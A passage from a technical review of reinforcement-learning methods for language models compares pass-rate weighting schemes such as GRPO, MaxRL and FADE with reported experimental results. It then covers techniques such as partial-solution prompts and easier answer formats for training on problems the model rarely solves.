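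The 61% and 88% figures also require enough rollouts to find the successes. Suppose half of the hard prompts have a pass rate of 0.78 and the other half 0.02, which gives the same average of 0.4. Exact maximum likelihood still gives the hard region 61% of the mass in the training mix, because the average of 1 − p depends only on the average pass rate. With T = 16, MaxRL gives it only 39%, since about 72% of groups for the prompts with a 0.02 pass rate contain no success.

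### Filtering as a weight of zero

Some methods discard prompts based on their rollouts, which amounts to giving those prompts zero weight. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

DAPO drops groups whose responses are all right or all wrong. These groups already have scores of zero under GRPO, so dropping them does not change the relative influence of easy and hard prompts on the average update. Refilling the batch makes each update larger and less noisy but requires more rollouts. In the running example with groups of 16, about 28% of easy groups and nearly all hard groups contain both right and wrong responses, so the developer has to sample about 3.2 groups for each one that DAPO keeps. Hard prompts make up 16% of the kept groups instead of 5%, but their share of the gradient mass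 stays at 26%.

A narrower filter does change the objective. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) keeps only groups whose measured pass rate lies within a band, such as 0.25 to 0.75. It then refills the batch to a fixed size, because letting the batch shrink, as some earlier methods did, could make training unstable.

With groups of 16, this band requires between 4 and 12 correct rollouts. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.4 meets the requirement 93% of the time, while one with a true pass rate of 0.05 meets it only 0.7% of the time. In the running example, hard prompts would make up more than 99% of the kept groups, and the developer would have to sample about 21 groups for each one kept. With the easy region almost absent from training, its failure rate could rise unnoticed. If the hard prompts had pass rates of 0.05,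 the same filter would remove nearly all of them too.

Bae and colleagues justify a band centred on 0.5 by calculating how far the model has to move to become optimal on a prompt. The optimal model makes the best trade-off between earning rewards and staying close to the initial model, with a penalty of strength β for departing from it. They show that the distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate. This lower bound is highest when p is 0.5.

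The derivation uses a second-order approximation that is accurate only when β is large. The exact distance is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, which is largest at a pass rate p of about 0.1 when β = 0.1. The argument therefore supports avoiding prompts with pass rates of 0 or 1, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the best centre for the band.

### Choosing a weight

Like the prompt marginal, the choice of w stops mattering if the model can solve every prompt and training continues long enough, because a pass rate of 1 on every prompt maximizes the objective for any increasing h. Davis and Recht add that with a single prompt, maximizing any of these objectives is the same problem.

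The case for maximum likelihood is weaker in reinforcement learning than in ordinary statistics. Sun and colleagues argue that its usual guarantees assume a fixed population generates the data, whereas here the model generates its own responses and changes as it trains. Davis and Recht note that log p is a true log-likelihood of the data only when a prompt has a single correct response, and they see no reason to prefer any h over plain expected reward. Sun and colleagues say the choice depends on how much a developer values progress on hard prompts, and they do not claim that their logarithm is best for every purpose.

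*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of the form p^(−γ), where p is the pass rate. Setting γ = 0 gives expected reward, and γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. For small pass rates, GRPO behaves like γ = ½. Zheng compares weights by how much they improve a chosen metric when every update has the same length, because otherwise a larger weight could look better just by producing a bigger step.

If prompts do not affect one another and noise is negligible, Zheng's formula implies that the best weight for one small step is the slope of the metric with respect to the pass rate p. For single-response accuracy, the slope is 1, so the objective is again expected reward. For pass@k, it is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which favours hard prompts. A developer who can check many attempts and keep a correct one therefore has more reason to emphasise hard prompts than one whose users see only one response.

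Noise limits how far this emphasis can go. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, expected-reward training, before any subtraction, multiplies that rollout's direction by 1/16, while MaxRL multiplies it by 1 and Zheng's method with γ = 2 by 8.5. If the rollout reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, a larger multiplier reinforces the fault more strongly. Zheng's results are theoretical and concern a single step, so they don't settle which weight is best over thousands of steps, during which hard prompts can become easier to learn from.

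### Density ratios and pass-rate weights

A developer can use importance weights and pass-rate weights together. The combined update is

**average over training prompts of [P(x)/Q(x)] × w(p(x)) × ∇p(x)**

The importance weight P/Q is a density ratio that reflects how much each prompt matters in the target, while the pass-rate weight w sets the value of an improvement at each pass rate. Neither can replace the other. Suppose a model solves 40% of contract-review prompts and 40% of crossword clues, and its users ask mostly about contracts. A weight based only on pass rates treats the two groups identically. A density ratio can favour the contract prompts, but if it is the same for all of them, it does not distinguish a contract question the model solves 5% of the time from one it solves 95% of the time.

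## Evidence on how much to emphasise hard prompts

Training objectives differ greatly in how much weight they give to hard prompts. We can't tell from their formulas which one gives the best model after thousands of updates, because learning from one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. In experiments, emphasising hard prompts has sometimes helped a great deal, often helped a little, and occasionally made models worse.

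### Training on only the hardest prompts

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which prompts a developer should choose when the budget covers only a tenth of them. They sampled five responses to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and ranked the problems by pass rate. They then trained models with GRPO on different tenths of the set. The table shows the gains in test accuracy, in percentage points:

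| Model | Easiest 10% | Middle 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Pikus and colleagues summarise their results as gains of up to 47% from hard prompts and 3% to 15% from easy ones. However, the largest gain in their tables is 40.3 points, and the range for easy prompts leaves out Llama.

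They attribute the difference to how often a group of rollouts contained both right and wrong answers, since GRPO learns nothing from the other groups. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 34% of training steps on the hardest prompts and 4% on the easiest. Llama started out much weaker at these problems, so even its easiest prompts gave mixed results in 21% of steps, and the choice of prompts hardly mattered.

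Comparing the hardest prompts with the easiest overstates the usual benefit in practice, because a developer who ignored difficulty would select a random tenth of the prompts. Against that baseline, the hardest prompts added only 1.0 to 4.7 points. They added 4 to 15 points on a second task, tracking objects through a series of swaps, but that experiment had only 12 training prompts and 125 test problems.

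Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it must have started below 61% on grade-school mathematics. That is low for a model of its size, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in a form the checker accepted. Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder competition questions, with eight attempts at each. The version trained on the hardest prompts solved six, and the original model solved five.

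### Keeping every prompt and changing the weights

A developer with a large set of prompts can keep them all and give the hard ones more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests MaxRL, which does this, on the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. Each model trained for 1,000 steps on POLARIS-53K, a set of about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to do equally well.

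Sun and colleagues used the same models and prompts, with 8 rollouts per prompt, to compare GRPO and MaxRL with CurveRL. These are their averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7B pass@1 | 1.7B pass@64 | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

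GRPO made the smaller model more accurate on a single attempt (pass@1) but slightly less likely to solve a problem within 64 attempts (pass@64). Replacing GRPO with MaxRL added about 1 point to pass@1 and 5 points to pass@64. CurveRL added another 0.2 to 0.3 points to pass@1 and 2.2 to 4.7 points to pass@64.

The gains therefore go mainly to developers who can generate many answers and check them, though some of the benefit remains without a checker. When Sun and colleagues took the most common answer among 2,048 responses from the smaller model, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 74.6% with GRPO, 77.2% with MaxRL and 78.8% with CurveRL.

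The difference in pass@1 between CurveRL and MaxRL is too small to show which is better for single answers. CurveRL was slightly worse than MaxRL on MATH-500 for both models. Changing one of CurveRL's own settings had a larger effect than the difference between the two methods. When Sun and colleagues estimated the distribution of pass rates from the last 50 training steps instead of the last 10, average pass@1 fell by 1.4 points on a similar set of benchmarks.

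Emphasising hard prompts can also take longer to show a benefit. Another experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over GSM8K. GRPO and expected-reward training reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL was behind at that point, so a developer who stopped there would have preferred GRPO, but MaxRL overtook both methods at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

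### Evidence for middling and easy prompts

Several training curricula, including the difficulty filter of Bae and colleagues and the value model of Gao and colleagues, instead favour prompts that the current model solves about half the time, where gradient mass under expected reward is highest. Pikus and colleagues describe a related method by Yifan Sun, Jingyan Shen and others (2025), which favours moderately difficult prompts and reuses recent rollouts. This method reached a target performance level 25% to 65% faster than plain GRPO across six combinations of model and dataset, though some of the speedup presumably came from reusing rollouts.

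These results are compatible with the success of training on the hardest tenth of GSM8K. Pikus and colleagues chose their hard prompts once, before training. A prompt that the model initially solves 10% of the time may reach 50% after a few hundred steps, while one that starts at 90% soon gets only correct answers. A curriculum that chooses prompts again at every step can select those near 50% from the start, but it has to keep its estimates of success rates up to date.

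The clearest evidence against emphasising hard prompts comes from a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) took prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 varied requests. They had a model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate reward model, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average score of ten responses.

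The hardest quarter of the prompts was less useful than an equal number of easier ones. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length:

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
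| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Removing the hardest quarter from the full training set slightly improved the Tulu and Mistral models. Keeping only the easiest 30% raised Tulu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.4% to 38.9%. Xiao and colleagues chose 30% because it scored best among several proportions on that same benchmark, so the gain is probably too optimistic. On a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard, the gain was 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral.

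One possible explanation is that DPO updates the model even when every response is bad. If all five responses to a mathematics problem are wrong, GRPO makes no update, but DPO still uses the highest-scoring one as an example to follow. Xiao and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing from 20 responses instead of 5, and by taking the preferred responses from a stronger model. Neither change beat ordinary training on the full set. They conclude that the model's capacity is the limit, which would fit the finding that Llama, the strongest of the three models, showed almost no gap.

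A low average score also differs from a low pass rate, because a reward model may give low scores to all responses to an unusual or ambiguous request, including good ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about preference training but only indirect evidence about tasks with verifiable answers.

### The same prompts can suit one model and not another

In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) identified 46 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter more for reasoning problems than for simple arithmetic. They scored and ranked training problems by how strongly each one activated these heads. Difficulty explained less than 2% of the variation in the scores. They then ran GRPO 58 times on different selections of problems.

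A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did best on three benchmarks when trained on the tenth of problems that activated these heads least, out of a varied set of 17,186. On those benchmarks, it scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than when trained on a random tenth, but on AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, it scored 1.6 points lower. The choice of problems made no detectable difference on a narrower set of Olympiad problems. A different selection worked best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

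The evidence for this score is weak. Chen and colleagues also selected problems using 46 randomly chosen heads, and the resulting models averaged 85.7% on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% for the best selection. Both averages varied by more than 2 points between training runs. The experiments are more useful as a warning that a selection rule tuned on one model and one set of problems may not work on another.

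Distillation gives stronger evidence of this kind. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Count*, studied on-policy distillation. They trained copies of the same Qwen3-4B student on the same 48 prompts and changed only the teacher. These are the scores on mathematics:

| Teacher | 48 mathematics prompts | 48 coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics | 46.5% | 30.9% |
| Trained on code | 24.8% | 34.1% |

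With the coding teacher, coding prompts were better even for improving mathematics. The teacher may give more useful feedback on prompts like those it was trained on. The overall pattern held in all five repetitions with different prompts or training seeds.

A few prompts were often enough. In one comparison, four prompts from one source gave the same mathematics score (32.55%) as 3,840 from another. This is possible because the student generates new responses throughout training and the teacher evaluates every token, so even one prompt produces a lot of feedback. The student also doesn't need to reach a correct answer to get feedback, which removes the main obstacle to learning from hard prompts under GRPO.

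The choice of those few prompts can still matter a lot. With a larger teacher, training on 48 GSM8K prompts gave a mathematics score of 31.1%, compared with 42.8% for 48 prompts from DeepMath, a more advanced collection. The gap stayed above 11 points when Wang and colleagues trained longer on GSM8K to match the amount of feedback. GSM8K and DeepMath differ in more than difficulty, so this doesn't show that harder prompts are better in general. Wang and colleagues also found no consistent improvement from removing GSM8K from a mixture of three sources, and random selection did about as well as the more elaborate methods they tried.

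### FADE: following the whole distribution of pass rates

Most of these experiments report only average scores. Decugis and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, also examined how different weights change the pass rates of easy and hard prompts during training. Their baseline is Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation and therefore maximizes expected reward. They compare it with MaxRL and with a weight of their own, called Power α:

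**w(p) = (1 − p)^(α − 1)**

The gradient mass is then p(1 − p)^α, which peaks at a pass rate p of 1/(1 + α), called the focus. When α = 1, the method is the same as Dr. GRPO and the focus is 50%. When α = 2, the focus moves to 33%.

#### Shift and stretch

To describe the effect of training, Decugis and colleagues convert each pass rate p to its log-odds, ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a simple model:

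**ℓ after = Λ + ν × ℓ before + noise**

The shift, Λ, is an improvement that all prompts share. The stretch, ν, shows whether easier or harder prompts gained more. If ν is 1, all prompts gain equally in log-odds, and if it is above 1, easier prompts gain more. For example, when Λ = 1 and ν = 1, a prompt at 50% rises to 73% and one at 2% rises to 5.3%. If ν is 1.23 instead, the first prompt still rises to 73%, but the second reaches only 2.2%.

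The stretch also determines how much a developer gains from extra attempts. If there is a long tail of prompts with pass rates near zero, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as

**1 − pass@k ∝ k^(−b)**

A larger slope b means extra attempts solve more of the remaining problems. For small pass rates, the fitted model turns p into about e^Λ × p^ν, which changes the slope from b to roughly b/ν. The shift Λ doesn't affect the slope, but on hard prompts it has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by e^Λ.

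Decugis and colleagues tested this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to fix software in up to 128 steps per task. It trained on 4,522 tasks, and they measured the slope on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real software problems:

| Training | Slope b | Unsolved problems removed by ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39 | 59% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.34 | 54% |
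| MaxRL | 0.37 | 57% |
| Power α = 2 | 0.39 | 59% |

The last column follows from the formula. Dr. GRPO flattened the curve because it stretched the pass rates, with a fitted ν of 1.23.

Decugis and colleagues had predicted a stretch of 1.19 from the weights and pass rates alone. If a prompt's log-odds of success were affected only by its own rollouts, they would rise at a speed proportional to the prompt's gradient mass. Under Dr. GRPO, the log-odds would then rise about 11 times as fast for a prompt with a 30% pass rate as for one with a 2% pass rate. Under maximum likelihood, they would rise 1.4 times as fast for the harder prompt.

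Dr. GRPO has a flatter slope, but it also produced the largest shift of the three methods, which raises pass@k for every k. The stretch hurts performance mainly when a developer can make many attempts.

#### A moving focus

On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the best pass@100 came from weights with a focus between 25% and 40%. A lower focus puts more weight on prompts with very few successes, which makes the updates noisier. The noise becomes a bigger problem as training continues, because many of the prompts still unsolved are too hard for the model or have faulty answers.

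FADE, their final method, therefore moves the focus during training. It keeps a running average p̂ of the model's pass rate and sets

**α = (1 − p̂)/p̂**

which places the focus exactly at p̂. If the model solves 25% of its rollouts, α is 3. By the time it solves half of them, α has fallen to 1 and the weight is the same as in Dr. GRPO.

FADE also monitors entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy falls below a target, the method pushes up to 3.3 times as hard against wrong responses, to stop the model from settling on a few familiar solutions. Entropy collapsed when Decugis and colleagues removed this second control, and pass@100 fell when they removed the moving focus.

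These are the results on the newer version of LiveCodeBench:

| Method | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@100 | 32B pass@1 | 32B pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 52.2% | 37.5% | 69.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| Power α = 2 | 40.3% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 82.9% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 85.3% |

A fixed emphasis on hard prompts helped the smaller model but slightly hurt the larger one, while FADE improved both. On an older version of the benchmark, however, the 7B model scored 56.1% with FADE and 56.3% with the best fixed weight, Power α = 2, although FADE needed 30,000 steps instead of 50,000. The reported margins of error cover random sampling at test time but not variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

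FADE could also respond badly to a mismatched training set, because p̂ is an average over training prompts. In the running example, 95% of those prompts are easy and the average pass rate is 95.1%. The formula would then give α = 0.05 and emphasise the easy prompts. With groups of 16, hard prompts would supply about 8% of the gradient mass, compared with 39% under expected reward. Decugis and colleagues avoided this by training on difficult problems. The 7B model's average pass rate was about 30% midway through training, and they removed easy problems from the 32B model's training set. A developer with many easy prompts would similarly need to train on harder ones, or calculate p̂ from a sample that matches the target.

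### Transfer and interference between prompts

Learning from one prompt can raise or lower the pass rate on another. For a small update under any of these objectives, the change in the pass rate of prompt x is approximately

**step size × average over training prompts x′ of w(p(x′)) × [∇p(x′) · ∇p(x)]**

The term in brackets is positive if the two prompts push the model's parameters in similar directions, so that learning from x′ also helps with x (*transfer*). If it is negative, the prompts *interfere*, and increasing the weight on x′ hurts performance on x more.

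In the software experiment, most of the improvement came from transfer between tasks. Average pass@1 rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on SWE-bench tasks that the model had never trained on, and from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training tasks. The model also did as well on training tasks it was seeing for the first time as on those it had already practised. Both sets consist of software repair tasks, so the result shows transfer to new problems of the same kind, but not whether it extends to other types of work.

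If transfer is this strong, the choice of weights matters less than the formulas suggest, because training on easier prompts also improves performance on hard ones. But transfer does not fully solve the problem. The hardest prompts still lagged under Dr. GRPO, and the share of training tasks on which all eight rollouts failed stopped falling at about 24%.

Emphasising hard prompts can be counterproductive because of interference, which both Decugis and colleagues and Sun and colleagues describe as conflict between gradients from prompts of different difficulty. *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in training for pass@k, which favours hard prompts. Such training can lower pass rates on easier prompts and so reduce pass@1.

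Pass@k can hide this damage. Suppose half of the hard prompts in the running example have a pass rate of 2%, and an update doubles it to 4% while lowering the pass rate on easy prompts from 98% to 97%:

| Prompts | Share of target | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | −1.0 points | almost none |
| Hard, initially at 2% | 10% | +2.0 points | +12.9 points |
| Other hard prompts | 10% | none | none |
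| **Whole target** | 100% | **−0.6 points** | **+1.3 points** |

At either pass rate, eight attempts at an easy prompt are almost certain to include a correct answer. Pass@8 would improve even though the model would get worse for a user who receives one answer.

In one experiment, Decugis and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems and tested it on mathematics. On AIME 2025, Power α = 2 had a much lower pass@1 than Dr. GRPO (27.4% compared with 46.1%) but a higher pass@100 (84.6% compared with 80.0%). On AIME 2024, Power α = 2 had a much lower pass@1 (41.2% compared with 58.4%) and also a lower pass@100.

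Decugis and colleagues did not measure whether the gradients conflicted in this case, so interference is only one possible explanation. Emphasising hard prompts can't be the whole cause either, because another of their weights emphasised successes on hard prompts in the same way but penalised failures mostly on easier prompts. The model trained with that weight scored 70.3% on AIME 2024 and 58.7% on AIME 2025, well above Dr. GRPO on both.

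### Why the results differ

The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement. MaxRL and CurveRL improved pass@64 several times as much as pass@1, and Dr. GRPO's main weakness on SWE-bench was that it gained less from extra attempts. Gains from extra attempts are a large benefit for a coding agent that can run tests on 50 candidate solutions. A chat service that gives one answer would gain only about a point from MaxRL or CurveRL, if the mathematics results carried over, and would face more risk from interference.

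Hard prompts also have to be solvable some of the time. "Hard" has meant different things in these experiments, from the hardest tenth of a school mathematics set to competition problems that a small base model almost never solves. The important measure of difficulty is the pass rate of the model being trained. Model strength can therefore seem to have opposite effects. Llama was weak at GSM8K, which made easy prompts more informative, but it was stronger than Tulu, which made hard UltraFeedback prompts less of a problem. In both cases, the gap between easy and hard prompts shrank.

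Label quality matters more as the emphasis on hard prompts increases. If 1% of the prompts in a set have wrong reference answers, they could make up a tenth of the hardest 10%. Weighting the whole set is safer than keeping only its hardest part, because reliable prompts still contribute to each update. Preference training has no reference answers, but it depends on a reward model that can rank responses to difficult requests.

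How much to emphasise hard prompts can depend on whether prompts or training time are limited. When a developer can collect or label only a few hundred prompts, it is wasteful to choose ones the model already solves. When training time is the limit, prompts of medium difficulty give more signal per rollout, and the GSM8K experiment with MaxRL shows that a strong emphasis on hard prompts may not help until late in training.

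If users see only one answer, a developer can reasonably start by maximising expected reward on a prompt mix close to the target. A moderate emphasis on hard prompts, such as a focus of about one third, is worth comparing with this baseline. The comparison should report pass@1 separately for easy and hard target prompts, because a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

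## Prompts the model never solves

When all of a prompt's rollouts fail, GRPO's update for that prompt is zero, so the weights described so far have no effect because they only multiply the update. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% produces an all-wrong group 92% of the time with 8 rollouts and 85% of the time with 16. At a pass rate of zero, every group is all wrong, whether the prompt's weight is 1 or 200.

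If the model in the running example always solves two of every five hard prompts and never solves the other three, the unsolved prompts make up 3% of the training set and 12% of the target, and they account for 12.0 of the 13.6 points of target risk.

Training objectives that encourage exploration don't solve this problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. A bonus for less predictable output made the model's word choice increasingly random but didn't make more problems solvable. Training for pass@k did worse than ordinary training, and larger values of k did worse still.

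### Covering prompts and covering responses

The training set in the running example covers the unsolved prompts, with 300 of them, but the model's own samples contain no good responses to them. A model has *response coverage* of a prompt when good responses are probable enough to appear in a realistic number of attempts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it by comparing the model π̂ with a reference distribution π, such as that of an expert solver. For N attempts, they define

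**Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N**

where x is a random prompt and y a response drawn from the reference. This is the share of reference responses that the model is at least N times less likely to write, so lower is better. Suppose an expert writes a particular proof half the time and the model writes it once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio is 500, so the model misses the proof at N = 64 but covers it at N = 1,000.

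Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. They also found that in a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse even as the model's average fit to the data, the usual measure of pretraining progress, kept improving.

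### Spending more rollouts

The simplest remedy is to sample more responses to the same prompt. This table gives the chance that a group contains at least one success:

| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5% |

Larger groups help a lot at a pass rate of 1%, but below 0.1% this approach takes a great deal of compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of rollouts between larger groups, more problems per batch and more training steps. The best group size rose with the total budget and then levelled off, sooner on hard problems than on easy ones. Groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. On hard problems, larger groups helped mainly by finding rare successes, which increased the number of problems the model could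 solve at least once.

Ordinary training can also make progress on problems that the model solves too rarely for an initial test to detect. The problems in *POPE* had produced no success in 128 attempts, but the starting model solved them 0.57% of the time when tested again. If every problem had that pass rate, 4.5% of groups of 8 attempts would contain a success. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems alone raised the pass rate to 13.6%, so those few groups may have been enough to start the learning.

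### Starting from part of a solution

Instead of waiting for luck, a developer can change the prompt so that the model succeeds more often. The method in *POPE*, Privileged On-Policy Exploration, adds the beginning of a human solution:

1. Give the starting model beginnings of different lengths, and keep the shortest one that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.
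2. Add an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
3. Train on equal numbers of guided and original prompts.

The model never trains to reproduce the human text. Qu, Setlur and colleagues used 256 hard problems and measured the results without guidance. HMMT 2025 is a competition outside the training set:

| Training prompts | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
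|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance added just 2 points to pass@1 but almost 10 to pass@16. It helped much more when easy problems outnumbered hard ones by about four to one, as they do in many training sets. Qu, Setlur and colleagues attribute this to interference from the easy problems. Part of the effect could instead come from the hard problems' larger share of the training prompts, which rises from 20% to 34% when guided copies are added. But they found some direct evidence of interference in an experiment with just two problems. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a related,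 equally easy one did.

Fine-tuning on the complete human solutions worked badly, giving a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard problems and lowering the HMMT score to 24.5%. Qu, Setlur and colleagues suggest that the solutions were too unlike the model's own reasoning. More guidance isn't necessarily better. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier account of the method, reports a test in which supplying the first quarter of the solution to every problem reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than ordinary training did.

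*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrefixRL, which doesn't need human solutions. PrefixRL samples from the starting model until it has one correct response to each problem. It then cuts that response off at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and appends each partial response to the problem to make a new prompt. Training uses these three prompts and the original, and updates the model only on its continuations.

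At a pass rate of 0.1%, the initial sampling takes 1,000 rollouts on average to find one correct response. But the developer does this sampling only once and can reuse the response throughout training, whereas in ordinary training the model has to produce a new correct response each time the problem comes up. Correct responses from earlier training runs also work.

Setlur and colleagues tested PrefixRL on 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all of 512 attempts. The best alternative was to fine-tune on the correct responses and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL matched its accuracy with half the computation, including the initial sampling. PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original problems was 45 points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with a Qwen model. The alternatives improved only slowly when their group size was raised from 8 to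 64. Beginnings written by the Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as its own.

### Easier formats and rewards for each step

A developer can also make a question easier without revealing the reasoning. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each problem in three easier formats: a choice of four answers, a choice of ten, and a partly hidden answer (for example, "1__" when the answer is 101). The model still has to write out the answer, not just the letter of an option. Each problem starts in the four-choice format and moves to the next format when the model gets at least half of its attempts right, ending with the original question.

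Easier formats also make correct guesses more likely. On problems the model never solved in 64 open-ended attempts, its accuracy was 33.8% when it was given four answer choices. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't solve a problem, it solved only about 12% of these problems, and about two thirds of its correct answers were guesses. Training would also reward the reasoning that led to those guesses.

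This may be why harder formats taught the model more. In a preliminary experiment, Chen, Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its correct responses in one format and tested it on the original questions. Accuracy rose from zero to 11.1% after training with four choices, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly hidden answers. Some of the gain could be memorisation, because the model had trained on correct answers to the same problems.

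The full method, which uses GRPO and moves through the formats, reached lower but more useful figures on a set of previously unsolved problems, with 10.1% for a Qwen model and 8.6% for a Llama model. Plain GRPO reached 6.4% for Qwen and 0% for Llama. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen scored 46.9% before training. Plain GRPO lowered that score to 31.9%, while the full method raised it to 51.7%.

Another approach changes the reward as well as the prompt. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), an expert model's solution is the source of many small tasks. Each task gives the model the problem and the expert's steps so far. The model reasons privately and then writes the next step, which earns a reward for its similarity to the expert's:

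**reward = 2 × length of matching text / combined length of both steps**

If the model writes 40 characters, the expert wrote 60, and 30 match, the reward is 0.6. Output in the wrong format scores −1. Rollouts can therefore receive different rewards, which GRPO needs, even when none would lead to a correct final answer. However, a valid step may receive a low reward if the expert didn't take it.

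Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 difficult questions. Its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.6% to 27.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 28.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone gave 24.5%, and fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning gave 16.6%. The gain depended on discarding tasks whose rollouts all earned similar rewards. Without this filter, the average was 24.7%. Deng and colleagues don't report whether the model learned to solve the training questions.

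### Carrying the skill back to the original prompt

All four methods change the prompt marginal again. Half of the prompts in *POPE*'s basic mixture contain guidance, and three quarters of PrefixRL's prompts contain part of a response. Step-by-step training also gives more weight to long solutions, because each step becomes a separate prompt. In a software experiment, Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 expert solutions into 134,000 prompts.

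Users don't normally send prompts like these. A guided prompt that never occurs among the target prompts has an importance weight of zero, so a developer who followed the weights would discard it. It is useful only if learning to solve it also raises the pass rate on the original prompt.

Setlur and colleagues prove that any model that does best on the original prompts and PrefixRL's prompts combined also does best on the originals alone, provided that the collected responses are correct and some setting of the model's parameters can reproduce all of them. Intuitively, a model that can write the whole response can also finish it from any point. However, the theorem describes a perfectly trained model, and the practical question is how much of the improvement on PrefixRL's prompts transfers to the originals before training reaches that point.

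The experiments found substantial transfer. Even when the model trained only on prompts that included the beginning of a response, its accuracy on the original problems eventually rose. Transfer was slower when all the beginnings were very long. In another experiment, the model saw one hard problem and its solution in the prompt and had to solve a second problem. When both needed the same strategy, pass@4 reached 63% on the second problem and 60% on the first, which the model had never practised solving. Training on the second problem alone reached only 18%. Unrelated problems gave no such benefit. This experiment used only three problems in total.

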